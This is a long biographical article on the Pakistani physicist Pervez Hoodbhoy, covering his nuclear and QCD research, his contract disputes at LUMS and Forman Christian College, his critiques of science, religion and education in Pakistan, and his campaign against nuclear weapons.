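# Pervez Hoodbhoy: physicist, educator and public commentator in Pakistan

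## Physics training, research and university posts

Pervez Hoodbhoy (born in Karachi in 1950) is a Pakistani nuclear physicist who taught for nearly five decades at Quaid-i-Azam University (QAU), the public university in Islamabad. In Pakistan he is known largely for his work outside physics: Urdu television series on science, newspaper columns on religion and education, and a long campaign against the nuclear weapons of both Pakistan and India. Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Pervez Hoodbhoy* (2013) introduced him to readers abroad as known equally for his academic work and his activism against nuclear weapons.

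### MIT and Islamabad

Hoodbhoy went to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on a scholarship at 19. By 1973 he had undergraduate degrees in electrical engineering and mathematics and a master's in solid-state physics. Islamabad Literature Festival's *Pervez Hoodbhoy* lists a Baker Award for Electronics in 1968, which seems to be before he reached MIT. The High Asia Herald's *FCC terminates Prof Hoodbhoy's contract* attributes the award to the IEEE, the international engineers' association. Neither source identifies the work for which he received it.

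In October 1973 he became a junior lecturer at Islamabad University, later renamed Quaid-i-Azam University. He taught there for two years while active in left-wing politics, then returned to MIT for a doctorate under the nuclear theorist John Negele. Some of his MIT teachers had worked on the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, and they influenced his later opposition to nuclear weapons.

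His 1978 thesis is titled *Time Dependent Correlations in Nuclear Dynamics*. In Physics Today in 1985, Negele compared a nucleus to a small drop of dense quantum liquid. A heavy nucleus holds a couple of hundred protons and neutrons, all acting on one another, and in the 1970s the full equations for their motion were far too hard to solve. Physicists usually start by treating each particle as moving in the average field of all the others, and follow that field as it changes, for instance while two nuclei collide. This averaging leaves out correlations, the extent to which one particle's position depends on that of a particular neighbour.

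While on the QAU faculty, he was a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Washington from 1981, spent a sabbatical year at Carnegie Mellon University in 1986, and held short visiting professorships at MIT and the University of Maryland. In 1984 he won the Abdus Salam Prize for Mathematics, named after Pakistan's Nobel laureate in physics. During these years his research moved from treating nuclei as collections of protons and neutrons to studying the quarks and gluons inside them. This work falls within quantum chromodynamics (QCD), the theory of the force that binds quarks and gluons into protons, neutrons and nuclei.

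### Electrons and the deuteron

In 1989 Hoodbhoy, Robert Jaffe and Aneesh Manohar published a theory of deep-inelastic scattering from spin-one targets. In this process, an electron hits a nucleus hard enough to strike a single quark. Physicists use the outgoing electron's angle and energy to work out how the quarks share the target's momentum. They express the result in structure functions, which depend on x, roughly the fraction of a proton's or neutron's momentum that the struck quark carried.

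Four structure functions describe a proton, which has spin one half. The deuteron, the nucleus of heavy hydrogen, consists of one proton and one neutron with a total spin of one, and it needs four more, called b1 to b4. Other theorists had studied parts of the problem, but *Target mass effects in deep-inelastic scattering on the deuteron* credits Hoodbhoy, Jaffe and Manohar with setting out the formalism, and adopts their nomenclature.

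Of the four, b1 is the one that experimenters have gone after. The spin of a deuteron can point along the beam (state +1), against it (−1), or have no component along it (0). The function b1 compares the quarks in state 0 with the average of the other two. Kumano and Kuroki (2026), in *Tensor-polarized parton distribution functions of the deuteron by a convolution model*, write it as

$$b_1(x)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_i e_i^2\left[\delta_T q_i(x)+\delta_T\bar q_i(x)\right],\qquad \delta_T q_i=q_i^{0}-\frac{q_i^{+1}+q_i^{-1}}{2}$$

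Here i runs over the kinds of quark, e is the quark's electric charge, q is the quark distribution when the deuteron is in the spin state given by the superscript, and a bar marks antiquarks. The formula does not depend on the direction of the quarks' own spins, so a measurement needs a polarised target but not a polarised beam.

If the proton and neutron moved around each other in a purely spherical state (an S-wave), b1 would vanish, because a sphere looks the same from every direction. The real deuteron is slightly elongated. Its wave function has a small D-wave part, familiar from low-energy experiments, and every term that contributes to b1 in the standard calculation contains that part. The standard prediction is therefore small, and a large b1 would point to something in the deuteron besides a proton and a neutron.

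Airapetian, Akopov and colleagues reported the first measurement sixteen years later, in *First Measurement of the Tensor Structure Function $b_1$ of the Deuteron* (2005). At HERMES, an experiment on the HERA storage ring in Hamburg, they passed a beam of 27.6 GeV positrons through deuterium gas. They changed the polarisation of the gas every 90 seconds so that one detector recorded all the spin states under nearly the same conditions. The asymmetry they extracted from about 3.2 million events was no larger than 0.02, but $b_1$ differed from zero below x = 0.1 and grew as x fell. They suggested that this growth has the same origin as nuclear shadowing, in which the nucleons at the front of a nucleus partly screen those behind.

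The HERMES values were surprisingly large, about ten times what the standard model of the deuteron predicts, according to *Progress on nuclear modifications of structure functions* (2016). Kumano and Kuroki still find the two very different. A sum rule also says that the total area under b1 should be zero if the antiquark distributions do not depend on the deuteron's spin state. HERMES found 0.0035 over the range it could reach, with a statistical error of 0.0010 and a systematic error of 0.0018. Adding those errors in quadrature gives about 0.002, so the total is less than two standard errors from zero, which is at most a hint of a nonzero value. Theorists can reproduce the HERMES points by adding exchanged pions and a six-quark state with a probability of about 0.15 per cent, but a fit to a single data set is weak evidence for an exotic state.

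The HERMES measurement of the function is still the only one published. In 2016 physicists expected the Thomas Jefferson National Accelerator Facility in Virginia to start a second around 2019. *Experimental Study of Tensor Structure Function of Deuteron* (2025) describes that experiment as approved, with 36 days of beam time, and mentions a proposal to get a value sooner from data that the laboratory took in 2022 and 2023. In October 2026 Kumano and Kuroki described the laboratory as still preparing for the experiment.

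### Gluons and the spin of the proton

The second example concerns a question that sounds as if it must have an answer. The proton's spin is one half, in the usual units, and it has to come from the quarks and gluons inside. Xiangdong Ji, Hoodbhoy's collaborator at Maryland, set out the sum in *Hunting for the Remaining Spin in the Nucleon*. In the common shorthand it reads

$$\frac{1}{2}=\frac{1}{2}\Delta\Sigma+L_q+J_g$$

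The first term is the spin of the quarks, the second their orbital motion, and the third the whole angular momentum of the gluons. It is tempting to go one step further and split the gluon term as well, into spin and orbital motion. The operator for gluon spin is

$$\vec S_g=\int d^3x\,\vec E\times\vec A$$

where E is the colour electric field, the QCD counterpart of an ordinary electric field, and A is the gauge potential. The trouble lies with A. Infinitely many potentials describe the same physical situation, much as a surveyor may measure heights from sea level or from the street. Fixing one choice is called choosing a gauge, and a quantity that changes with the gauge is not a property of the proton alone.

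The gluon spin operator depends on the gauge, but X. Chen and F. Wang had argued that its value in a particle such as a proton does not, if the particle has definite helicity (spin along the direction of motion). Hoodbhoy, Ji and Lu, in *Implications of Color Gauge Symmetry For Nucleon Spin Structure*, had calculated the gluon spin for a quark in two gauges and got a different value in each. Hoodbhoy and Ji (1999), in *Does the Gluon Spin Contribute in a Gauge-Invariant Way to Nucleon Spin?*, set out to reconcile the results.

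They found that Chen and Wang's proof covers only changes of gauge that do not themselves depend on A. Going from the covariant gauge to the light-cone gauge, in which one component of A is zero everywhere, takes a transformation that does depend on A, and there the proof fails. Hoodbhoy and Ji then derived a general rule for such moves: the value of an operator in the light-cone gauge equals the value, in the covariant gauge, of the operator after the transformation. Applied to the gluon spin in a single quark, to the lowest order at which the effect appears, the rule gives a difference between the two gauges of

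$$C_F\,\frac{\alpha_s}{2\pi}\,\ln\frac{Q^2}{\mu^2}$$

The factor C_F is 4/3 for the three colours of QCD, α_s is the strength of the force, and Q and μ are the upper and lower cutoffs of the calculation. The difference is not zero and matches the earlier calculation with Lu. The gluon spin's share of the proton's spin therefore depends on the gauge, so the answer to the question in the title is no.

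The gluons' total angular momentum is still well defined, and collider experiments still measure something definite. *Gauge-Invariant Decomposition of Nucleon Spin and Its Spin-Off* explains that the gluon polarisation in high-energy scattering equals the gluon spin in one particular gauge, for a proton moving extremely fast. The argument continued after 1999. According to Wakamatsu (2013), Chen and others later divided A into a physical part and a pure-gauge part, which makes each term of the spin sum gauge-invariant, but his own group then found that the division is not unique. *Proton spin after 30 years* (2020), a review of the field, cites both of the Hoodbhoy papers.

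### Retirement and two disputed contracts

Hoodbhoy reached QAU's compulsory retirement age of 60 in 2010 but continued teaching advanced physics there without pay. He stopped in either 2020 or 2021. Islamabad Literature Festival and Folio Books' *Pervez Hoodbhoy* both date his teaching from 1973 to 2021, while other sources give 2020 as the final year.

His next regular post was at the Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS), a private university. He told The Express Tribune in October 2012 that he had joined as a visiting professor in January 2011, eligible for a three-year contract. That November, he said, LUMS told him that a new policy limited contracts to one year at a time. He received the one-year contract in April 2012, backdated to January, and on 11 October the dean of science told him that LUMS would not renew it. Hoodbhoy said the reasons included failing to help recruit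 and mentor faculty and having "too much on his plate". He had also heard that LUMS did not employ visiting professors over 60. But an unnamed LUMS official told the newspaper that the dean had just discussed 15 visiting professors, all over 60, and that some had won approval.

Hoodbhoy suspected that he was losing his post at LUMS because of a course he had introduced, "Science and the Contemporary World Order", which he said had caused "ideological differences". It dealt with science and politics and, by some accounts, religion. Global Voices' *Pakistan Dr Pervez Hoodbhoy Fired from LUMS* (2012) quotes his letter to the vice chancellor, Adil Najam, which complained of "an ever shifting set of reasons", and reports a petition with 1,215 signatures in his support. Najam replied that Hoodbhoy was "not being expelled, terminated or fired" and that his contract simply ended in December. He said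 that all visiting faculty went through a similar review and that the choice of courses had not influenced the decision.

Haider (2012), a newspaper columnist, thought in *The Pervez Hoodbhoy-LUMS dispute* that LUMS should have kept Hoodbhoy but saw no evidence that it had singled him out. The policy on staff over 60 had affected several other senior teachers, including Hoodbhoy's long-time colleague A. H. Nayyar, who turned down an adjunct post. These cases support Haider's view, but the official said that LUMS made exceptions, so the kind of motive Hoodbhoy alleged remains possible. Neither side's account shows that the course decided the matter. The contract ran out in December 2012, though some biographies say he held the post into 2013.

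In 2013 Hoodbhoy moved to Forman Christian College, another private university in Lahore, as distinguished professor of physics and mathematics. That post also ended in a quarrel. *FC College Terminates Pervez Hoodbhoy Citing 'Overstaffing'* (Naya Daur, June 2020) reported that the college would not renew his contract because it had too many staff. The publisher Bilal Zahoor objected in The High Asia Herald that Hoodbhoy held an endowed chair, so a foundation, not the college, presumably paid his salary. Nayyar wondered whether someone else wanted the chair, but said he did not know.

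In his letter of resignation, dated 3 July 2020, Hoodbhoy reported a different reason. He said the rector had written to him on 20 June that he did not meet the college's academic standards or teaching requirements, and that its Academic Standards Committee had recommended against keeping him. Hoodbhoy protested that no committee had contacted him about any shortcoming in eight years, and wrote that he had been "tried and sentenced in absentia". According to The Express Tribune's *Hoodbhoy resigns from FC College after administration terms contract 'non-renewable'* (2020), he believed the college was punishing him for an article on online learning in Pakistan, which had led to a televised discussion with the chairman of the Higher Education Commission (HEC), the government body that funds and regulates universities.

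The college's side is much harder to assess. Neither Dawn, the English-language daily, nor The News, in *Shrinking space for academics who teach critical thinking*, could reach its spokesperson, so the public learned the rector's case mostly from quotations in a letter by Hoodbhoy, who disputed it. Overstaffing and poor standards are also rather different grounds for letting a professor go. The Committee of Concerned Scientists, in *Pakistani Academics Leaving Positions Due to Retribution for Criticizing Administration* (2020), a letter to Prime Minister Imran Khan, grouped the case with those of two political scientists in Lahore and saw a crackdown on professors who criticised the military or seemed to promote secularism. The committee's letter gives no evidence about how the college reached its decision on Hoodbhoy. He turned down a final year without the possibility of renewal and gave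 120 days' notice, which ran to the end of October 2020, the month in which his existing contract expired anyway.

Hoodbhoy was also an adjunct professor of physics at the University of New Brunswick in Canada from 2021, with a listed term running to 2025. The Karachi Literature Festival's recent biography, *Pervez Hoodbhoy*, names several of his foreign posts but not this one, so the appointment may well have lapsed, though neither its end nor a renewal is confirmed.

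## Science, religion and education in books, television and columns

In 1991 Hoodbhoy published *Islam and Science: Religious Orthodoxy and the Battle for Rationality*. The book argued against "Islamic science", which the government of General Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, Pakistan's military ruler from 1977 to 1988, had promoted as an alternative to Western science. Hoodbhoy (2007) returned to the argument in "Science and the Islamic world", an article in *Physics Today*, and supported it with figures.

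Promoters of Islamic science wanted to base it on moral principles such as the unity of God and the rejection of tyranny, and ranked revelation above reason as a guide to knowledge. Others read verses of the Qur'an as literal statements of physics. At a series of expensive conferences, some scholars calculated the temperature of Hell and others the chemical composition of djinns. Hoodbhoy complained that none of them had built an instrument, run an experiment or proposed a testable hypothesis.

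He had met this kind of reasoning early. Physics Today's *Physicist Pervez Hoodbhoy proselytizes for secular rationality in Pakistan* (2012) quotes a column in which he recalled his head of department at QAU in 1973. This man had published a calculation that Heaven is moving away from Earth at one centimetre per second less than the speed of light. He started from a verse that makes worship on one holy night worth a thousand ordinary nights, and took the thousand as the time-dilation factor of special relativity, the factor by which a moving clock runs slow. Hoodbhoy ridiculed the logic but accepted the arithmetic, which is also wrong. For a large factor γ, the gap between the speed v and the speed of light c is

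$$c-v\approx\frac{c}{2\gamma^2}$$

and a γ of 1,000 gives about 150 metres per second.

### Why science declined

In Hoodbhoy's account, Arab culture had no science when Islam began, around 610. In the mid-eighth century Muslim conquerors encountered Greek learning, and caliphs in Baghdad ordered translations into Arabic and filled their courts with visiting scholars. Muslims, Christians and Jews worked together, and the Mutazilites, who tried to combine faith with reason, dominated politics. Their rivals, the more dogmatic Asharites, fought them over questions such as free will and predestination. The orthodox side won, and philosophy, mathematics and science gradually became marginal. Hoodbhoy holds that no major discovery has come out of the Muslim world in the seven centuries since.

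The dates fit this account only loosely. The Mutazilites lost the caliph's backing around 850, and Ibn al-Haytham wrote his great work on optics more than 150 years later. Al-Kashi's calculation of pi to 16 decimal places, made in Samarkand in the 1420s, also counts against the claim of "no major discovery". So the defeat of the rationalists at court cannot have ended science by itself, though a slower loss of patronage and tolerance might have.

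For the present, Hoodbhoy used the 57 members of the Organization of the Islamic Conference (OIC) to stand for the Muslim world. These are his main comparisons:

| Measure | Muslim countries | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists, engineers and technicians per 1,000 people | 8.5 | World 40.7; OECD countries 139.3 |
| Share of the world's scientific literature | 1.17% (46 countries) | India 1.66%; Spain 1.48% |
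| The same, Arab countries only | 0.55% (20 countries) | Israel 0.89% |
| Research spending as a share of national product | 0.3% | World 2.4% |

OIC countries had about 1,800 universities, of which 312 published journal articles. Even the 20 most productive averaged less than one citation per article. According to official statistics, Pakistan had produced eight patents in 43 years.

The staffing figures, and apparently the shares of the literature, were already old, as they come from a Malaysian study published in 1997. Elsewhere in the article Hoodbhoy puts the number of scientists, engineers and technicians in OIC countries at 400 to 500 per million, about a twentieth of the figure in the table, so the two counts must use very different definitions. The gap with richer countries is wide on either count. He also warns that publication totals can make a country's science look stronger than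 it is. Iranian chemists tripled their output between 1998 and 2003, but many of the papers duplicated their own earlier work, and others were plagiarised.

Hoodbhoy then considered the usual explanations. He rejected the idea that Muslim countries keep women out of higher education, since women made up 41 per cent of university students in Pakistan and 67 per cent in Kuwait. He also disputed that Muslims reject new technology, citing mobile phones that show the direction for prayer. He gave some weight to poverty and to language, noting that about 80 per cent of scientific literature appears first in English and that the whole Arab world translated about 330 books a year, a fifth of the number translated in Greece.

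Hoodbhoy thought money could not be the main answer, because governments were already spending more and getting little for it. He thought the deeper cause was attitudes. He raised an objection himself, that a bridge engineer or a microbiologist can do good work without any view on the origin of the universe, so a country only needs to build enough laboratories and schools. He answered that even routine science depends on the habit of checking claims regardless of who made them. In his view, a society that treats authority as absolute and revelation as a source of physical facts will not teach that habit, and without it research becomes "butterfly-collecting".

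His evidence for this step came mostly from his own campus. QAU had three mosques, with a fourth planned, and no bookshop. No Pakistani university, including QAU, had let the Nobel laureate Abdus Salam set foot on its campus, because he belonged to the Ahmadi sect, which the state had declared heretical in 1974. After the 2005 earthquake, which killed more than 90,000 people in Pakistan, most of the science students in his class discussions accepted that God had sent it as a punishment. Hoodbhoy and his colleagues also thought that students, particularly veiled women, had become more timid and asked fewer questions over the years. These are a teacher's impressions, with no comparison group. They show that the attitudes existed at QAU, but not how much they reduced research.

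He blamed Western policy as well as religion for the rise of fundamentalism. Muslim leaders in the mid-1950s were secular, he argued, and Western governments then helped overthrow several of them, supported conservative oil states and armed Islamist fighters in Afghanistan. He also cited believers such as the Iranian reformer Abdolkarim Soroush, who see no conflict between Islam and the changes that science needs.

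### The letters of January 2008

Physics Today printed several replies to Hoodbhoy, along with his answer, under the heading *Islam, science, and free and open inquiry*. Demirkan and Beketov (2008) reversed his account of history. They thought Muslim scientists had drawn their inspiration from the Qur'an, and that decline began when faith weakened, religious schools dropped secular subjects, and Genghis Khan and later some European powers brought destruction. They also proposed literacy and school science as measures of progress, and noted that the seven Muslim countries with the highest literacy were all from the former communist bloc. This is hard to reconcile with their argument about faith, because those countries had spent decades under governments hostile to religion.

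Hoodbhoy (2008) asked for evidence that Muslims became less observant after the 13th century. The caliphs who sponsored the best science, Harun al-Rashid and al-Ma'mun, were casual about ritual, and the orthodox still condemn them for it. He also asked why weaker faith would have ruined science in the Muslim world but spurred it in Europe after the Enlightenment. That is a good question, although he might have agreed with the complaint that religious schools dropped secular subjects.

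Another correspondent, Toufic Hakim, suggested judging Muslim countries by the big technology projects of the Persian Gulf. Hoodbhoy replied that multinational companies had built Dubai with oil money. Hakim also wanted to know how the West could help. Hoodbhoy wrote that it could supply equipment and chemicals, but not the freedom to ask questions.

Gad-el-Hak (2008), an engineering professor in Virginia, agreed with Hoodbhoy on everything except his treatment of democracy. Hoodbhoy had played down the lack of democracy, arguing that science had survived under Hitler and Stalin. Gad-el-Hak pointed out that dictators who want to conquer need science for their armies, as the early caliphs did, while most rulers in the Muslim world today want only to stay in power and have no use for it. This objection is serious because it explains the same neglect of science through rulers' interests, without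 assuming a general Muslim attitude. Hoodbhoy did not address it in his reply.

Hoodbhoy told Denis MacEoin in an October 2009 interview for Middle East Quarterly that little had changed since the article. He now called Islamism, the radical political form of Islam, a bigger obstacle than the traditional clergy.

### Television, translations and The Black Hole

Hoodbhoy also promoted science to the general public. He made three series in Urdu on science and education for Pakistan Television, the state broadcaster, as well as documentaries on nuclear weapons and Kashmir. In 2001 he refused a Pakistani state award, the Sitara-i-Imtiaz. UNESCO gave him its Kalinga Prize for the popularisation of science in 2003. The American magazine Foreign Policy put him on its 2011 list of global thinkers, and the University of British Columbia gave him an honorary doctorate in 2019.

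According to the Islamabad Literature Festival, Hoodbhoy has led Mashal Books, a non-profit publisher in Lahore, since 1988. Mashal translates books on modern thought, human rights and the emancipation of women into Urdu, which slightly eases the shortage of translations he complained of in 2007.

In 2022 Hoodbhoy founded The Black Hole, a space in Islamabad for talks on science, art and culture. In *Pakistan's Voice of Reason*, a 2025 article in the Indian American magazine Khabar, he said that communities in Muslim countries generally centre on the mosque, and that he wanted a secular place where anyone with recognisable competence could speak on science, history, the environment or politics. Recordings of the talks get millions of views online, but he called The Black Hole "a tiny project" and hoped others would copy it across Pakistan.

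His newspaper columns reached a wider public, appearing in The Express Tribune by the start of 2012 and in Dawn by 2016. In an early column, he marked a year since the murder of Salmaan Taseer, a politician whose own guard shot him for questioning the blasphemy law. Lawyers had showered the killer with rose petals. Hoodbhoy traced the celebrations to sermons in the country's estimated 250,000 mosques. Physics Today interpreted this as a call to censor the sermons, which would be an awkward position for an advocate of free inquiry.

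### What children learn at school

Many of the columns are about education. Hoodbhoy told Khabar that an excess of Islamic education trains children to memorise from a very early age, and that they go on to learn physics, chemistry and mathematics in the same way. In *Pakistan's Higher Education System*, Hoodbhoy (2009) complained that even master's and doctoral students would defend an answer by saying that it was in the textbook.

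Brookings' *A failed curriculum reform* also describes teachers who still relied fully on rote learning, and examiners who still tested it, after a new curriculum had supposedly replaced it. It is much less clear whether religious lessons are the cause. Hoodbhoy noted in 2009 that classical schooling in Victorian England also trained the young to reproduce existing wisdom. In *Dumbed down deliberately*, published in Dawn in August 2023, he wrote that pupils have no motive to master concepts if memorising is enough for high marks, a second reason that has nothing to do with religion. Examinations like that would produce rote learning in any country. Hoodbhoy does not compare pupils who sit the same examinations after different amounts of religious teaching, which would be necessary to separate the two causes.

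In his 2023 column, Hoodbhoy opposed the Single National Curriculum, which Imran Khan's government had proposed and Shehbaz Sharif's government then pushed harder. He reported that many schools had dropped their library period to make room for the religious material. On one child's report card, someone had crossed out "Art" and written in "Nazira", the reading of the Qur'an. A column in ThePrint compared the plans for the first five classes with the syllabuses of two large madressah (religious school) systems and concluded that ordinary schools would demand more rote learning than the madressahs did.

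Schools that prepare richer children for British O- and A-level examinations largely escape these rules, sometimes by bribing inspectors. Hoodbhoy listed ten of Pakistan's rulers, from Ayub Khan to Shehbaz Sharif, and said that none had sent a child to a madressah or an Urdu-medium school. He concluded that the ruling class wants other people's children to be obedient. The double standard is clear, but the motive is his inference. In the same column he also gives a more ordinary explanation, that parents care about marks and few demand anything better.

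He worried as much about the content of the books as about the method. In *Textbooks kudos to Punjab* (Dawn, November 2017), he quoted the official 1995 primary curriculum, under which children were to make speeches on jihad and martyrdom, learn about "India's evil designs against Pakistan" and collect pictures of soldiers and policemen. Schoolbooks from the Zia years dated the birth of Pakistan to 712, when an Arab army reached Sindh.

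Improvements in Punjab's new textbooks prompted the column. The books dated Pakistan's birth to 1947 and suggested experiments that a child could do, and one included the speech in which Muhammad Ali Jinnah, Pakistan's founder, said that religion was no business of the state. But they did not explain why East Pakistan had wanted independence, and they left out Operation Gibraltar, the Pakistani venture in Kashmir that set off the war of 1965. When Hoodbhoy asked 250 to 300 students at the GIK Institute, supposedly one of the country's best universities, about the operation, nine had heard of it.

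Hoodbhoy (2013), in *Banning a textbook*, described how Punjab's government panicked when a journalist accused it of secularising the country through a new Urdu reader. He found that Sindh's textbooks were as bad as ever and that those of Khyber Pakhtunkhwa, in the north-west, were getting worse. Hoodbhoy (2016), in *Promoting anti-science via textbooks*, quoted a biology book from Khyber Pakhtunkhwa that called evolution one of the most "unbelievable and irrational claims" in history. Brookings' *Understanding The World Through Our (New) Textbooks* gives his ranking of the provinces some outside support. It judged two Punjab books of 2013–14 markedly better than Sindh's, though still distorted about Pakistan's place in the world.

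Hoodbhoy believes that the older curriculum helped to produce the militants who appeared a generation later, some of them from mainstream schools. The timing fits, but much else happened in those years, including the war in Afghanistan, which he had blamed in 2007, and he cannot measure how much the textbooks contributed. In a letter to Dawn, *Punjab textbooks*, a reader agreed that the courses needed an overhaul but objected that all nations hide some facts and that school history exists to build patriotism.

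### Universities and payment by the paper

Pakistan began in 1947 with one teaching university and 644 students. By 1973, when Hoodbhoy joined QAU, he thought some of its departments were as good as those of a middling American university. In "Pakistan's professor mafia", published in Dawn in July 2017, he dated the great setback to 2002, when the HEC tied university teachers' pay and promotion to how many papers they published, and a lecturer's salary no longer depended on how well he taught.

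In the 1970s, becoming a full professor required 12 papers and 15 to 20 years of experience, and many of Hoodbhoy's colleagues retired without becoming one. By 2017, a student might publish 10 to 15 papers during a doctorate. At the International Islamic University, five people had just received doctorates in quick succession, in subjects from finance to psychology, all under one supervisor who had held a PhD for only five years. In his column, Hoodbhoy described professors who used their students as factory labour, produced fake research and protected one another on committees, while honest young academics lost heart as incompetent colleagues passed them. He does not estimate how many papers are fraudulent, so readers cannot tell whether he is describing most departments or only the worst ones.

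Pakistan's spending on higher education rose from 3.9 billion rupees in 2001–02 to 33.7 billion in 2006–07, and spending per student rose from about 30,000 rupees to 135,000. Hoodbhoy said in 2009 that this had brought marginal improvement at best. Times Higher Education's *Greed not good for Pakistan academy's moral fibre* (2009) quotes him as saying that the money had made the problems worse. But in *Reforming our universities* he had also congratulated the chairman of the Higher Education Commission on achievements that no earlier government could match, before warning that the changes might prove "lethal".

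That founding chairman, the chemist Atta-ur-Rahman, blames different causes for the damage. In The News' *Higher education in turmoil* he wrote that academics were "becoming deeply frustrated" by the lack of research grants and instruments, and that many had left Pakistan. He also attacked a "cumbersome verification system" for staff with PhDs as an intrusion on the universities' autonomy, intended to stifle the doctoral programme. The two men disagree about control as well as money, because Hoodbhoy wants outsiders to check what professors know, while Atta-ur-Rahman regards such checking as a way of suppressing research.

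The HEC has a strong case on access. In Dawn's *Restructuring Higher Education*, the economist Ishrat Husain credits the HEC era with raising enrolment from 2 to about 12 per cent of the age group, and student numbers from about 200,000 to 2.5 million.

The evidence on quality favours Hoodbhoy. CDPR's *Restructuring higher education institutions* (2025) finds that the quality of research does not suggest a high return on two decades of investment. It puts graduate unemployment at around 30 per cent, though a weak economy could account for part of that. Tariq Banuri's testimony is more telling because he was a later chairman of the HEC and had good reason to speak well of its graduates. According to The Kathmandu Post's *Bottom of the pile* (2024), Banuri said that Pakistan had at most 10 to 15 real universities, out of some 260. When the commission interviewed new PhDs, many could not name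 a book they had read in recent months. This evidence does not isolate the effect of paying for papers, since the universities were also expanding very fast, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the doctoral programme mainly needed more money and fewer checks.

In *The bright side of higher education*, a reply to the "mafia" column, Razzaque and Ilyas (2017) agreed that most universities looked bleak but thought the HEC had taken "a half-step forward in the right direction".

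Hoodbhoy also quarrelled with his university over property. QAU had a dispute over its land in 1996, and in December 2016 he published "Land grab at QAU — again" in Dawn, asking whether public universities should now buy rocket launchers and armoured vehicles.

### What he would do instead

In the 2009 paper Hoodbhoy proposed a way to count how many students get a real education, as opposed to a place on the rolls:

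$$\text{genuine access}=Q\times\text{enrolment},\qquad Q=\sum_i W_i Q_i$$

Each Q_i scores one feature of a university from zero to one: its teachers, its students, its basic facilities, its governance and ethics, and its general atmosphere. The weights W_i add up to one. A university with 10,000 students and a Q of 0.3 would count as educating 3,000. Hoodbhoy left research out because corruption had made its value in Pakistan so uncertain. He had no data to put into the formula and admitted that planners would have to choose the weights by judgement.

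By 2017 he had grown more sceptical about scoring teachers. He wrote in Dawn that judging even one person's teaching was difficult, and that religion, sect and friendship would bias the results. He proposed instead to test only whether teachers know their subject. In the hard sciences, a candidate could solve problems from the back of an international textbook or pass the supervised exam for an online course from MIT or Stanford. This would identify a physics professor who cannot solve a quadratic equation, one of his examples from 2009, but would reveal little about whether someone can teach.

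In 2009 he also wanted the government to lift the ban on student unions, though he expected religious extremists to try to exploit the change, and to recruit lecturers from India, who he thought would adapt easily and expect lower salaries than other foreigners. In 2023 he wrote in Dawn that Pakistan should close its education ministries and invite bids from Finland, Singapore, Japan, China, Vietnam and five other countries to rebuild the school system. The ten-year contract would be renewable only if pupils did better in standardised tests of reading, comprehension and mathematics. He acknowledged that the plan "cannot fly".

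## Opposition to nuclear weapons in Pakistan and India

Hoodbhoy has campaigned against nuclear weapons since at least the 1980s. In *SAY NO TO INDIAN & PAKISTANI BOMBS!*, a talk he gave at MIT in May 1998, he said that Pakistani peace activists had spent 15 years urging their government to stay out of a nuclear competition with India.

The nuclear competition between Pakistan and India began in the 1970s. In December 1971, India's army helped East Pakistan break away as Bangladesh. The next month, Pakistan's president, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, told a meeting of scientists in Multan to build a bomb. India tested a nuclear device in 1974, and both countries tested weapons in May 1998. A year later they fought at Kargil, in the mountains of Kashmir, a region both claim.

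Some of the early design work on Pakistan's bomb took place at Hoodbhoy's own university. In *The Man Who Designed Pakistan’s Bomb*, Hoodbhoy (2013) recalled how the theoretical physicist Riazuddin, whom Abdus Salam had picked for the job, bought declassified American reports for a few hundred dollars and in 1973 began work on a bomb that would need no more than 20 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. At the time, Hoodbhoy was only dimly aware that something big was going on.

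### From MIT to the Exit Control List

Hoodbhoy told Spencer (2016), in *Pakistan's Bomb*, that he had opposed nuclear weapons in every country since he was an undergraduate, when he studied under Manhattan Project veterans who felt guilty about their work. He did not name them, but the most likely candidates are Victor Weisskopf, Philip Morrison and Bernard Feld. MIT lists all three among the Los Alamos veterans on its faculty who urged the United States to give up its nuclear weapons. Weisskopf told UPI (1985), "We thought that this weapon would make wars -- big wars -- impossible," and said he felt guilty when he saw the weapons multiply instead.

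Feld ran the Pugwash Conferences, a scientists' arms control movement, from 1974 to 1978, and Weisskopf also took part, according to MIT News' *MIT, Pugwash have long-time links*. Hoodbhoy later sat on the Pugwash Council. He is a sponsor of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, and has served on the UN Secretary-General's disarmament advisory board and the International Panel on Fissile Materials, which tracks world stocks of plutonium and enriched uranium. In 2010 he and his colleague Nayyar received the American Physical Society's Joseph A. Burton Forum Award, which recognises work on public issues that involve physics.

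At home, his opponents called him a traitor. Hoodbhoy told Spencer that he had stopped A. Q. Khan, the head of Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme, from taking land belonging to QAU. He said Khan then had him placed on the Exit Control List, which bars people from leaving Pakistan, by alleging that he had sold nuclear secrets to the United States, Israel and India. Hoodbhoy said he had to persuade the government that he was no threat before he could travel.

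He gave Spencer no date, but the land dispute began in 1996. Times Higher Education's *Land sale leads to thuggery* (1997) reported that about 200 university staff, many of whom hoped to profit from a housing scheme on the land, had marched on the physics department in January and shouted death threats at Hoodbhoy and Nayyar. The story of Khan's part in the travel ban comes from Hoodbhoy himself.

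### A book and two films

*Confronting the Bomb*, which Hoodbhoy edited in 2013, collects 17 articles by Pakistani and Indian scientists. The articles came out of a Princeton University project run by the physicist Zia Mian. Hoodbhoy was a visiting scientist there in 2011 (Sarwar, 2013, *It is essential for Pakistan and India to make peace*). He told Physics Today that he would have liked to include people who had built the weapons, but most of them saw the bomb as their life's achievement. He said a few had admitted to qualms in private, but he was sure they would never do so in public.

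He also helped make two documentaries. *Pakistan and India Under the Nuclear Shadow* (2001) presents the arms race as opponents of the bomb see it. *Crossing the Lines* (2004), a 45-minute film about Kashmir, aims to take neither country's side. In a column collected in *Stories written by Pervez Hoodbhoy*, he describes an email from a young stone-thrower in Srinagar, in Indian-administered Kashmir, who was outraged by Indian rule but mostly agreed with the film. Hoodbhoy himself criticizes both governments and the militants. In the same column, he warns Kashmiri nationalists against giving more space to religious extremists.

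### The case against the bomb

Hoodbhoy makes his case most fully in *Nuclear fears, hopes and realities in Pakistan* (Hoodbhoy and Mian, 2014), an article that draws on several chapters of the book. It begins with the effect of the weapons on the generals who control them. Around 1987, when the first bomb was ready, Pakistan's army came to believe that Pakistan could support militants in Kashmir with little risk, because India would not dare to strike back across the border and the fear of a nuclear war would bring in Western mediators.

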